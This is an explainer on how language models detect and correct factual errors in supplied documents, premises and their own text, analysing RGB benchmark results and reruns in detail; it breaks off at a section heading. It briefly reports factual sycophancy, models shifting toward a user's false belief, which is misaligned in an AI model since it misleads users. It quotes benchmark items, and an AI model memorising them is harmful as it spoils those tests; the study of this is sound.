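# Error correction after detection in language models: whether noticing a false document leads to the right answer

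## What it means to detect and to correct an error in a document

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes an answer by predicting one small piece of text after another. People often paste in a report along with their question, or the software around the model adds web search results, and some of this material contains factual errors. A model detects an error if its output states that something in the supplied text is false, or shows this by another criterion the testers have stated. It corrects the error if it gives the true answer in place of the false one. Researchers measure detection and correction separately because a model can do either without the other.

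### Memory, context and retrieval

A model can draw a fact from its memory or from its context. Memory, short for parametric memory, is the knowledge that the model can recall without any document. It is stored in the model's parameters, the huge number of internal values that training adjusts. Context is all the text that the model receives with a request, including instructions, the user's words, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and search results. Context changes with every request, while memory stays the same until someone changes the parameters.

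Knowledge fixed at training goes out of date. To address this, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of documents that a search step fetches and places in its context. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator then received the question joined with the chosen passages and wrote the answer. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia has nothing on a prize from 2021, but an operator can swap in a newer copy without retraining the generator. Later systems often replace the retriever with a web search engine, which brings in newer text but also unreliable text.

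A closed-book question is one asked with no documents attached. Closed-book accuracy, the share of these questions that a model answers correctly, is the usual measure of what it "knows". Here, "knows" means only that the model answers correctly without documents.

A knowledge conflict occurs when a model's context and memory disagree. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term for contradictions between two parts of the context, such as two search results that give different dates, and for contradictions within memory, where a model's answer to a question changes with the wording. A model can therefore know a fact when asked in one wording but not in another.

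The survey traces conflicts between context and memory to two main causes. One is outdated memory, in which case the model should follow the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before the summer of 2026, which has Argentina as world champions in men's football, and a line in its context reporting that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. The other cause is misinformation in the context, whether an honest mistake or planted text, in which case the model should rely on its memory. The two cases look alike to the model, since in both the context has one name and memory has another. Always following the document would therefore make the model repeat planted falsehoods, while always following memory would make it miss real changes such as Spain's win.

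The kind of fact can help show whether a document is wrong. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) separates static facts, which have only one possible version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. The reigning world champion is a temporal fact, but the winner of a particular year's prize is static, so being newer doesn't make a document more likely to be right about it.

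### One altered document

On 7 October 2021 the Swedish Academy announced in a press release, *The Nobel Prize in Literature 2021* (2021), that the prize went to Abdulrazak Gurnah, a novelist born in Zanzibar and active in England. Suppose a tester takes a copy of that release and replaces his name with that of Louise Glück, the poet who had won the year before. The result is a counterfactual document, meaning one that a tester has altered so that it gives a false answer. The tester puts it in the context and asks who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. The same model, asked closed-book, answers "Abdulrazak Gurnah". (The question itself comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items, that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) published in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.)

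A tester needs the closed-book check to tell a model that gave up a fact it knew from one that never knew it. A model with no memory of the 2021 prize would have good reason to go by an official-looking press release, and would answer "Louise Glück". The answer would be false, but it's hard to call the behaviour unreasonable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion sometimes turns out to be true.

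The marking scheme must also be stated, because testers have marked this sort of item in opposite ways. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formally described how to make such items in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They start with a question q, its answer a, and a passage c that contains the answer, then replace every mention of a in the passage with another name a′ to make a new passage c′. In their example, a passage on the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 becomes one on the United States declaring war on Taiwan. They counted a′, Taiwan, as the right answer because they wanted to know whether a model reads the passage or answers from memory. The Nobel item is made the same way, but its right answer is still a. A model that always follows the passage would therefore get full marks under their scheme and none under the scheme used for the Nobel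 item.

Either scheme can be right, depending on what the user asks for. A faithful summary of the altered release names Glück (preferably with a note that the name is wrong), but a user who asks who won wants the real winner. *Task Matters* (2025) argues more generally that the balance between context and memory should be adjusted to the task. Below, the user has asked a factual question, and a correct answer is one that is true in the world.

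### Four possible outcomes

When the context contains the altered release, there are four possible outcomes, because the model either flags an error or doesn't, and its final answer is either right or wrong.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Error flagged** | "The document names Louise Glück, but the winner was Abdulrazak Gurnah." | "The document is wrong about Louise Glück. The winner was Annie Ernaux." |
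| **Error not flagged** | "Abdulrazak Gurnah." | "Louise Glück." |

Ideally, the model flags the error and gives the right answer. If a document names the wrong winner, the user then learns the correct name and that the document is wrong, which is a reason to check its other statements and to correct or remove it. The user can also see that the model and the document disagree, and can check the answer if they doubt the model.

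When the model flags the error but answers "Annie Ernaux," who won in 2022, the user still gets a false name. A model may also say that the release seems to contain a mistake but give Glück as the winner anyway, or it may reject Glück and name nobody. None of these responses corrects the error, but a user who acts on the flag is better off than with no flag, because it warns that the document is in dispute and that the name needs looking up. Checking the original press release takes a minute and settles the matter. A user who takes the flag as a sign that the model checked its answer carefully may trust "Annie Ernaux" more than an unflagged answer, and is then worse off than with no flag.

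A right answer without a flag is mostly harmless for a user who wants only the name. But the false document stays in use, and its next reader may not have a model to consult. A user who has read the document now sees two names and no explanation, and may well believe the press release because it looks official. Testers also can't tell from the answer alone how the model reached it. A model would write "Abdulrazak Gurnah" if it had compared the document with its memory and rejected the document, but also if the document had no influence on the answer.

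In the worst of the four outcomes, the model does not flag the error and answers incorrectly. The user receives a false name and a document that seems to confirm it, but the model took the name from that document, so the document provides no independent support.

The common measures follow from this table. The error detection rate is the share of items containing an error on which the model flags it (the top row divided by the whole table). Accuracy with false documents is the share of all these items that the model answers correctly, whether or not it flags the error (the left column divided by the whole table). The error correction rate is the share of flagged items that the model answers correctly (the top-left cell divided by the top row).

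All of this assumes that the document contains an error. A model given the genuine release may still object that Gurnah was not the winner. This is a false challenge, an objection to a true statement. A program that objected to every document would have a perfect error detection rate, but its objections would be useless for telling faulty documents from sound ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) therefore test models on both sound and faulty questions. On the sound questions, a response earns five points if it attempts no correction and one point if it "corrects" something true.

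### Three places where an error can sit

So far the false name has been in a supplied document. It could also be in the user's question or in something the model wrote earlier, which would change the test.

The question "Why did Louise Glück win the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature?" has a false premise, meaning that it takes a false statement for granted, here that she won that year. Linguists and some of the papers call this a "false presupposition". *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected such questions from an online forum where people ask for simple explanations; one person asked how power plants store current, which they don't. These questions have no direct answer. The best available response is to deny the premise and explain, so the correction is the answer. One cell of the table is therefore nearly empty, because a model can hardly be right about why Glück won in 2021 without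 challenging the premise. *CREPE* divides the work into a detection task (is there a false premise?) and a writing task (state the premise and its correction). Many later methods, as Wang and colleagues describe them, extract the premises from the question, check each against memory or documents, and then write a response based on the results.

The false name can also come from the user, who might say, "I'm fairly sure it was Glück." Shapira and colleagues use the term factual sycophancy for a model's movement towards a user's mistaken and unsupported belief. To find out how much the user matters, they change only the source of the false claim, from the user to a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

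Finally, the error may be in the model's own earlier text. For example, it may have written "Louise Glück" two paragraphs ago and now be building an essay on that answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares this kind of error with one from outside. The question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the false answer is 3. In one version, the 3 appears in the user's message. In the other, the tester inserts it into the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and lets the model continue. Nothing else differs, so a model that corrects the 3 only in the user's message knows the arithmetic but fails to use it in its own reply.

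Experimental results for one of these places may not hold for the others. The wording and apparent authority of the claim differ, and so does what counts as a good response. A question about a false document can still be sound, while a question with a false premise is itself flawed. Training may also have given a model plenty of practice in disputing other people's statements but little in disputing its own. A method that makes a model more alert to false premises might also help with false documents, but it would need to be tested on them.

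### Four steps from error to answer

Getting from the altered press release to a useful answer takes four things, each of which can go wrong while the others go right.

**Noticing the error.** A model can notice a false statement only if it conflicts with something, usually the model's memory but sometimes a second document or the rest of the same one. For example, if a tester changes only the winner's name in a press release about a prize, the release may describe Louise Glück, an American poet, as a novelist born in Zanzibar. A model could detect that mismatch without remembering who won. Some researchers look for signs of detection in the model's hidden states, the numbers that represent the text at a given layer of the computation, rather than in its answer. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read from these states a property such as "this premise is false". A successful probe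 shows that the information is there, but the user doesn't see it unless it reaches the answer.

When the name in a document conflicts with the name a model remembers, the model has to decide which is wrong. The football and Nobel examples both contain such a conflict, but the model should believe the document in one and its memory in the other. A model can notice the conflict, and even mention it, and still give the document's answer.

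**Finding the true answer.** A model can detect that a claim is false without being able to give the true answer. It might recall that Glück won in 2020 and conclude that the release is wrong, but have no answer for 2021. Rejecting Glück still leaves every other writer alive in 2021 as a candidate. The right name then has to come from memory, another document in the context or a new search.

A model may have everything it needs to correct an error and still not tell the user about it. If the user asks for a French translation of the altered release, the model can fulfill the request with a fluent text that names Glück as the winner. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) is about cases like this, where a routine task request keeps a model from making a correction it could have made.

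The four steps are a way of sorting failures, and a model may not carry them out in order. It may produce the answer without a separate decision step, and a model that ignores the document can give the right name without completing most of the steps. A tester also can't always tell from the answer which step failed. "The document is wrong, the winner was Annie Ernaux" points fairly clearly to a failure in finding the answer, but a plain "Louise Glück" could come from a failure at any of the four steps.

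## How the error correction rate is measured

Chen and colleagues introduced the error correction rate in 2023 with their Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB). Longpre and colleagues had already given models altered documents and recorded which answer they gave. RGB also records whether the model reports an error and, if it does, whether it then gives the right answer.

The "counterfactual robustness" part of RGB consists of 200 of its 1,000 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, which come with documents that contain factual errors. The other 800 test whether a model can find an answer among irrelevant documents, decline to answer when no document contains one, or combine facts from several documents. The results below come from the counterfactual robustness part or later reruns of it, except for a few refusal rates, which come from another part of RGB.

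### The 2023 test

Chen and colleagues took the questions for the rest of the benchmark from the latest news, so that models would have to rely on the documents. For this test, they needed questions that a model could answer without any documents, so they had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) write them. For example, given a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in medicine, ChatGPT produced a question about the 2021 literature prize and the answer "Abdulrazak Gurnah". The researchers checked the answers by hand, collected web pages on each question through Google, and cut the pages into passages of up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words). They then replaced the right answer in the passages with a false one, also by hand. To illustrate the test, they use the question of which city hosted the 2004 Olympic Games, with New York replacing Athens in the documents.

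Each question came with five documents and a prompt, which was the same for all four parts of the benchmark. The prompt warned that the documents might contain irrelevant or incorrect information and gave instructions for three cases. If the documents contained the correct answer, the model was to give it. If they did not contain the answer, the model was to reply that it could not answer because of insufficient information. If some of the documents contradicted the facts, the model was to write "There are factual errors in the provided documents." and then give the correct answer.

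The fixed sentence made flags easy to count by computer. Since models don't always follow instructions exactly, the researchers also had ChatGPT judge whether each response pointed out a factual error. RGB therefore has two error detection rates, one by exact match and one by ChatGPT's judgment.

A correction test makes little sense for a model that doesn't know the answers, so the researchers first asked the questions closed-book, without any documents. Most of the six models did badly. The researchers kept only those with accuracy above 70%, a threshold they chose because it was reasonably high but still let in more than one model. ChatGPT passed in both languages, and Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from Alibaba, passed in Chinese. ChatGPT had an advantage because it had produced the questions itself as things it knew.

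The results, all in per cent, were as follows.

| Model and language | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with false documents | Detection, exact match | Detection, model judge | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 57.14 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 33.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 25.00 |

ChatGPT answered 89 of the 100 English questions correctly without documents and 9 with false documents, so the documents made it miss at least 80 questions that it could otherwise answer. The prompt included a warning about errors and instructions for handling them.

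Chen and colleagues point out that retrieval-augmented generation was never designed to catch such errors. Its designers assumed that the model lacks the knowledge and needs the documents to supply it. A model that relies on its documents is therefore working as intended, but users can still get wrong answers when their search results contain fake news.

### Four items out of seven

The correction rates are based on very few items. With a detection rate of 7% on 100 English questions, ChatGPT flagged seven items, so its correction rate of 57.14% means it got four of them right. In Chinese, ChatGPT flagged three items and got one right (33.33%), while Qwen-7B-Chat flagged four and got one right (25%). The denominator for the English rate must be the judge's count of seven, because exact matching found eight flags, and no whole number of right answers out of eight gives 57.14%.

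A confidence interval shows how little four out of seven can establish. For k right answers among n flagged items, with p = k/n, the Wilson interval (a standard choice for small samples) runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With k = 4 and n = 7, p is 0.571 and z²/n is 0.549. The middle of the interval is (0.571 + 0.274)/1.549 = 0.546, and the distance to either end is 0.458/1.549 = 0.296. The interval therefore runs from about 25% to 84%.

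One out of three gives an interval of 6% to 79%, and one out of four gives 5% to 70%. All three intervals include the range from 25% to 70%, so the table doesn't show whether ChatGPT corrects errors better than Qwen-7B-Chat, or better in English than in Chinese. One more right answer from Qwen-7B-Chat would have doubled its score. The detection rates are more precise because each is based on 100 items. Seven out of 100 gives an interval of roughly 3% to 14%, which is low even at the upper end.

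### Splitting accuracy into its parts

Every right answer comes either with a flag or without one. This gives a formula that links the measures:

P(right) = P(flag) × P(right given flag) + P(no flag) × P(right given no flag)

P(right) is accuracy with false documents, P(flag) is the error detection rate, and P(right given flag) is the error correction rate. RGB does not report the last term, the accuracy on unflagged items, but the other numbers determine it. For ChatGPT in English:

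0.09 = 0.07 × 0.5714 + 0.93 × P(right given no flag)

The first product is 0.04, which leaves 0.05 for the second. Dividing by 0.93 gives 0.054, so ChatGPT was right on about 5% of the items it did not flag. In whole items, the four outcomes for each row of the table are:

| Model and language | Flagged, right | Flagged, wrong | Not flagged, right | Not flagged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 4 | 3 | 5 | 88 |
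| ChatGPT, Chinese | 1 | 2 | 16 | 81 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 1 | 3 | 11 | 85 |

In all three rows, most right answers came without the model flagging the documents. In Chinese, ChatGPT gave 16 of its 17 right answers without objecting to them. Someone who looked only at detection and correction would miss these answers.

The formula also suggests that ChatGPT lost more accuracy in 2023 by failing to flag errors than by failing to correct the ones it flagged. If it had corrected every error it flagged, its accuracy in English would have risen only from 9% to 12%, because it flagged so few. If it had flagged every error and still corrected 57% of them, its accuracy would have reached 57%.

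That second calculation assumes that the correction rate would stay at 57% on the 93 items that ChatGPT did not flag, but the seven flagged items were not a random sample. ChatGPT may well have flagged them because it remembered those answers best. If so, prompting it to flag the others would produce many objections with wrong answers. For the same reason, the gap between 57% on flagged items and 5% on the rest does not measure how much flagging helps. ChatGPT is more likely both to flag an item and to answer it correctly when it remembers the fact firmly, whether or not flagging helps it answer.

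### What counts as correct

The benchmark's public scoring scripts count a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it as a string of characters, ignoring capitalization. Some questions have several accepted spellings. For example, a question about the 2022 medicine prize accepts both "Svante Pääbo" and "Svante Paabo".

Checking whether an answer contains a name from a list of accepted spellings takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If the question is who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature, "Louise Glück won, a year before Abdulrazak Gurnah" would pass because it contains Gurnah's name. A right answer would fail if its spelling weren't on the list.

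The scripts count any response containing the words "insufficient information" as a refusal. They code it as −1, instead of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, without checking whether it contains the answer. A response such as "The documents contain insufficient information, but the winner was Abdulrazak Gurnah" would get no credit for the name when the script computes accuracy.

For detection, the exact-match script searches only for the phrase "factual errors" or its Chinese equivalent. It would miss "the document contains a factual error" and would count "I found no factual errors". The judge can avoid both mistakes because it reads the whole response. It is instructed to decide whether the response mentions errors in the document, not whether the response is accurate, and it isn't given the question or the documents. An objection to a true detail in the altered passage would therefore count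 as a detection, as would an objection to the planted name.

Other results from RGB show how many refusals can be missed by searching for a fixed sentence. In the part where no document contained the answer, models were supposed to write a prescribed refusal. Chen and colleagues found ChatGPT's exact refusal in 24.67% of the English responses, but their judge found some form of refusal in 45%. The gap was wider in Chinese, at 5.33% against 43.33%. On the altered documents the two methods differ by only one or two items, but flags are so rare that this can change the count substantially. For ChatGPT in Chinese, the judge found three flags and exact matching found one.

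RGB's scoring scripts mark an answer as wrong whether it repeats the planted name or gives something else, such as "Annie Ernaux", although these are different failures. A tester could count them separately by using the field for the false answer. *Data Loader for RGB Dataset*, a program for reading the benchmark's files, lists this field next to the one for the true answer.

### A rerun with a newer model

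In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) ran the English test on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It scored 96% closed-book and 71% with false documents, with a detection rate of 77% and a correction rate of 100%. Their table lists GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the original study, at 93%, 9%, 7% and 57.14% on the same four measures. The last three figures match those from 2023, so the table may reuse the old results.

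The improvement in detection, from 7% to 77%, is far too large to be due to chance. Amamou and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's better performance to the knowledge stored in a more complex model. Stored knowledge can't fully explain it, at least if knowledge means closed-book accuracy. Without documents, GPT-4o-mini answered three more questions per hundred correctly than GPT-3.5 (seven more than ChatGPT in 2023), but with false documents it answered 62 more correctly. It may be less likely to abandon the same facts when a document contradicts them, or it may be better at following an instruction to report errors. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

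The study mainly tested whether a knowledge graph helps. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a "won" link from a writer to a prize. The researchers used GraphRAG, an existing system in which a language model extracts people, places and their relations from documents, groups closely related ones, and summarizes each group. The answering model works from this material instead of the original passages. The researchers built a new graph for each question using only the documents retrieved for it, so the graph had no outside source for correcting a planted name.

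The experiment had four versions. One kept RGB's prompt, one used GraphRAG's own, a third told the model to rely only on the supplied knowledge, and the last let it combine that knowledge with memory. The table gives the results in per cent. The added column is the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate, which should equal the share of all items that the model both flagged and answered correctly.

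| Model and version | Accuracy with false documents | Detection | Correction | Detection × correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain documents | 9.00 | 7.00 | 57.14 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, graph with RGB's prompt | 1.00 | 4.00 | 25.00 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, graph with GraphRAG's prompt | 7.00 | 60.60 | 95.00 | 57.6 |
| GPT-3.5, graph only | 3.00 | 15.15 | 13.33 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, graph and memory | 24.24 | 94.94 | 95.74 | 90.9 |
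| GPT-4o-mini, plain documents | 71.00 | 77.00 | 100.00 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, graph with RGB's prompt | 11.11 | 16.16 | 81.25 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, graph with GraphRAG's prompt | 8.00 | 62.26 | 98.38 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, graph only | 0.00 | 62.62 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, graph and memory | 35.35 | 100.00 | 85.85 | 85.9 |

The same model's detection rate on the same questions can range from 16% to 100%, depending on the prompt and the form of the documents. The lowest figure for GPT-4o-mini came with RGB's own prompt, so the wording did not cause that fall from 77%. Perhaps the graph removes surrounding details, such as a birthplace in Zanzibar, that would have made a false name look out of place, but the study did not test this.

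GPT-4o-mini's "graph only" row is the clearest case of detection without correction. The model flagged about 63% of the items and answered none of them correctly. A model that obeys an instruction to use only the supplied knowledge can't answer from memory, and the altered documents contain only the false name, so it can object but has no source for the true answer.

### When detection times correction exceeds accuracy

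Something is wrong with six of the ten rows. A response that is flagged and right is also simply right, so the last column can never be larger than the accuracy column. For GPT-4o-mini with plain documents, it is 77% against 71%. Putting those figures into the formula gives

0.71 = 0.77 × 1.00 + 0.23 × P(right given no flag)

and the unknown comes out at −0.26, which no probability can be. With graph and memory the mismatch is much worse, 85.85% against 35.35%. Most of the percentages from the graph versions fit a total of 99 items, which would mean that the model flagged all 99 and corrected 85 of them, but answered only 35 correctly.

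The numbers in a row therefore can't all come from the same responses marked by the same rule. A possible explanation is that RGB's code contains two rules for counting a correction. The script used with the judge requires the right answer to appear in the response. The main script, which finds flags by exact match, accepts any flagged response that isn't marked 0, including refusals, which are marked −1. The response "There are factual errors in the provided documents. I cannot answer because of insufficient information" thus counts as a correction under the main script, but not as a right answer in the accuracy count.

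That would explain the row for GPT-4o-mini with plain documents well. That row would take 71 right answers and 6 refusals, all of them flagged. The row for GPT-4o-mini with graph and memory would take at least 50 flagged refusals, and the row for GPT-3.5 at least 66. Those counts are less plausible, though still possible with prompts that encourage refusal. Amamou and colleagues label their detection rate as the judge's version, and the judge's script has the stricter rule, which also counts against this explanation.

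The figures could also come from separate runs. The code has a switch that replaces the usual prompt with a fact-checking one and saves the responses in a different folder. If accuracy came from one set of responses and detection and correction from another, the columns would not have to agree. Randomness between two runs might produce 71 and 77, but a gap of 50 points would require a real difference in the prompt or the marking. It isn't possible to tell from the published numbers which of these happened.

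If the accuracy column is correct and describes the same responses, the correction rate can't exceed accuracy divided by detection. For GPT-4o-mini with plain documents, that limit is 71/77, or 92%, which would still be an excellent result. With graph and memory, it is 35% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for GPT-3.5. Amamou and colleagues conclude that the version with graph and memory is the best at both detection and correction. If these limits hold, it is the best only at detection, because it flags nearly every error but fails to correct most of them. If the accuracy column is wrong, their conclusion could still be right. Anyone with the original responses could check this quickly.

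### Comparing models that flag different items

An undated web page, *RAG System Evaluation on RGB Dataset*, has results for five more models, all with openly available weights. Its percentages are consistent with a test of 50 questions, and in its five-model table the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate never exceeds accuracy. A separate one-line table lists three of Llama's four figures under DeepSeek's name, which looks like a mistake. The rates below come from the page, and the last column is calculated with the formula.

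| Model | Closed-book | Accuracy with false documents | Detection | Correction | Right when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 14% | 34% | 29.41% (5 of 17) | 2 of 33 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 94% | 12% | 24% | 33.33% (4 of 12) | 2 of 38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 22% | 34% | 52.94% (9 of 17) | 2 of 33 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 100% | 44% | 68% | 61.76% (21 of 34) | 1 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 100% | 72% | 50% | 84.00% (21 of 25) | 15 of 25 |

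Qwen-2.5-32B and the DeepSeek model both answered every question correctly without documents. With false documents, Qwen flagged 34 errors to DeepSeek's 25 but gave 22 right answers to DeepSeek's 36. Ranking the models by detection would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy. Most of DeepSeek's lead in accuracy came from the 15 questions it answered correctly without flagging an error.

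The correction rates of DeepSeek and Qwen can also be misleading. Both models flagged and corrected 21 items, but DeepSeek's rate is 84% and Qwen's is 62% because Qwen flagged nine more items in total. Those nine may have been hard questions on which DeepSeek repeated the false answer without flagging it, or questions that DeepSeek answered correctly without comment. The correction rate does not distinguish these cases because it excludes items a model did not flag.

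Suppose two hypothetical models have identical memories. After flagging an error, either would answer correctly on 90% of 20 easy questions and 30% of 80 hard ones. One model flags only the easy questions and corrects 18 of 20, a rate of 90%. The other flags all 100 and corrects 18 easy and 24 hard ones, a rate of 42%. The second model corrects 24 more errors than the first, but its correction rate is less than half as high.

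Reporting all four outcomes for every model avoids this. So does reporting the share of all items that a model both flagged and answered correctly, which is 42% for both Qwen and DeepSeek. To compare correction alone, a tester could use only the items that both models flagged, although the 2023 results contain almost no such items.

The reruns may also differ in the test itself. RGB's code lets the tester choose how many documents are altered, irrelevant or genuine. If the numbers of irrelevant and genuine documents are set to zero, the model gets only altered ones. *Data Loader for RGB Dataset* instead combines three altered documents with two irrelevant ones. A model might be less likely to accept a false name that appears in three documents than one that appears in five, so RGB results are comparable only if the mix is the same.

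### Knowledge, warnings and sound documents

The 70% rule checks whether a model knows enough answers overall, but not whether it knew the answer to each question it flagged. ChatGPT failed 11 of the English questions closed-book, and its three flagged but wrong answers could all be among those 11. If so, it corrected all four flagged errors for which it knew the answer. If it knew all seven answers, it noticed the errors but still gave three wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly without documents. These are very different failures, and a correction rate of 57.14% is compatible with both. Qwen-7B-Chat missed 23 questions closed-book, so its correction rate is even harder to interpret. Reporting the rate only for questions that the same model answered correctly closed-book would remove most of this ambiguity.

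The threshold matters less for newer models, which answer 94% to 100% of questions correctly without documents (closed-book). Qwen-2.5-32B flagged 34 errors and answered 13 of those questions wrongly. Lack of knowledge is very unlikely to explain the wrong answers, since the model had answered every question correctly closed-book.

RGB's prompt also makes the task easier than ordinary use by warning the model that the documents may be wrong, telling it what to do if they are, and supplying the sentence to respond with. Chen and colleagues state that they test only this situation. Someone who pastes in a press release and asks who won a prize gives no such warning. The RGB results don't show how often a model would object in that case, and it could be much less often. The prompt's help makes the low rates of 2023 more striking and GPT-4o-mini's 77% less reassuring.

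A prompt that invites objections can also lead a model to object to correct documents. This part of RGB cannot measure such false challenges, because every question in it comes with altered documents. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate of 100% with graph and memory could mean that it recognised every planted error, or only that it would write the prescribed sentence whatever the documents contained.

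## How models notice an error, and how often

A model's detection rate depends on what the testers count as detection, and it can be high under one definition and low under another. In RGB, the model must produce a fixed sentence. Other studies count any explicit objection, a refusal to answer, or an answer that replaces the false fact with the true one without saying so. Some ignore the answer and look for a signal in the model's hidden states.

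### What counts as noticing

Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a train and asks whether the bus on the tracks is at a station. If the model replies "There is no bus, that's a train," it has detected the error by almost any standard. If it replies "Yes, the train is at a station," it has replaced "bus" with "train" without objecting. If it replies "Yes, it's at a station," it could have mistaken the train for a bus, or it could have noticed the error and answered the question the user obviously meant.

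The train example comes from *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 20 vision-language models, models that take images as well as text. The test has ten questions for each of 1,080 images. The first three describe an object correctly, and the other seven repeat one false description of it. Two judge models mark the answers. An answer counts as a correction if it explicitly objects to the false description or uses the true one without comment. Over the seven false turns, correction rates ranged from 1% for one of the LLaVA-OneVision models to 69% for Qwen-VL-Max.

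The test uses images and the error comes from the user, so the rates don't carry over to an altered press release. They do show that a low correction rate can be poor evidence of what a model noticed. GPT-4o corrected 48% of the false descriptions, the newer GPT-5 only 8%, and GPT-5.4 29%. GPT-5 probably tends to answer the question without correcting the description, rather than being that much worse at telling a train from a bus. Ma and colleagues don't treat this as an error, and they note that their score doesn't distinguish harmless accommodation from a failure to notice. Models corrected a wrong identity (bus for train) 56% of the time on average but a wrong location only 15% of the time, perhaps because the location often made no difference to the question.

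Repetition also lowered the rate. For half of the models, it fell by more than five percentage points between the first false turn and the last. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 37% to 27%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models stopped noticing, since people may also stop correcting a slip that someone keeps making.

Counting right answers given without a flag can also reverse a ranking. In the 50-question rerun of RGB, Qwen-2.5-32B leads the DeepSeek model by 68% to 50% when only flags count. When unflagged right answers count too, DeepSeek leads by 80% to 70% on the same responses.

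Abstaining is another borderline case. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) uses 110 false-premise questions, such as ones about a property of something that doesn't exist, to test a language model that runs on the user's device. It counts both abstaining and correcting the premise as good responses. The model abstained on 31% of the questions and made up an answer to the other 69%. Three comparable models (Gemma, Llama and Ministral) made up answers 43 to 62 percentage points less often. Abstaining spares the user a false answer, but it doesn't tell them what is wrong with the question. Someone who asks why Louise Glück won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2021 and hears "I don't know" may go on believing that she did.

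### Saying that there is a conflict, and finding it

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tests how models handle conflicts through three tasks of increasing difficulty. The model had to identify when a text conflicts with its memory, determine whether the conflict affects a particular question, and give both the text's answer and its own.

The researchers worked mainly with GPT-3.5. For each of 9,083 topics in 20 fields, they had the model write about 50 words from memory. They then replaced a name, date, number or place with another of the same kind, or swapped the topic itself for a different one. The model had written the original text, so it could produce the fact in question, though that fact may not have been true. These tasks test whether a model notices a disagreement, not whether it can tell which version is wrong.

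In the first task, the model received either the original or the altered text and had to answer yes or no to "Does the given context conflict with what you know?" Recall, which here is the same as the detection rate, is the share of altered texts that got a "yes". Precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right.

| Prompt, first task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 99.9% | 14.4% |
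| Four worked examples | 99.9% | 35.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| The researchers' four-step prompt | 89.3% | 72.8% |

The four-step prompt told the model to recall what it knew about the topic, pick out the sentences it could check against that knowledge, check them one by one, and then check the rest against everything else it knew. This prompt found the most conflicts, but it also led the model to dispute more original texts than step-by-step reasoning did. If the test used as many original texts as altered ones, the model disputed about 0.1% of the originals with step-by-step reasoning and nearly 9% with the four-step prompt, calculated as recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

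Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that models do well at saying that a conflict exists but struggle with the other two tasks. How well models do on the first task depends on the prompt. The researchers rank prompts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. The plain question scored 0.25. Only the prompts that made the model work through the text scored clearly above 0.67, with a best of 0.80.

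The second task added a question about either the altered part of the text or some other part, so "yes" was right in only one of four combinations. The best prompt by F1 had the model pose and answer smaller questions first. It reached a precision of 90% but found only 47% of the relevant conflicts. Four worked examples raised recall to 86% but cut precision to 40%. With one positive case in four, the model therefore said "yes" in about 44% of the cases where the right answer was "no". Some of the difficulty lay in the items themselves, since human checkers found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of the sample for the first task but only 83.5% for the second.

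On the third task, GPT-3.5 gave both answers correctly only 3% of the time with a plain prompt, mostly because it gave just one answer. The best prompt raised this to 57%.

### Conflicts between documents

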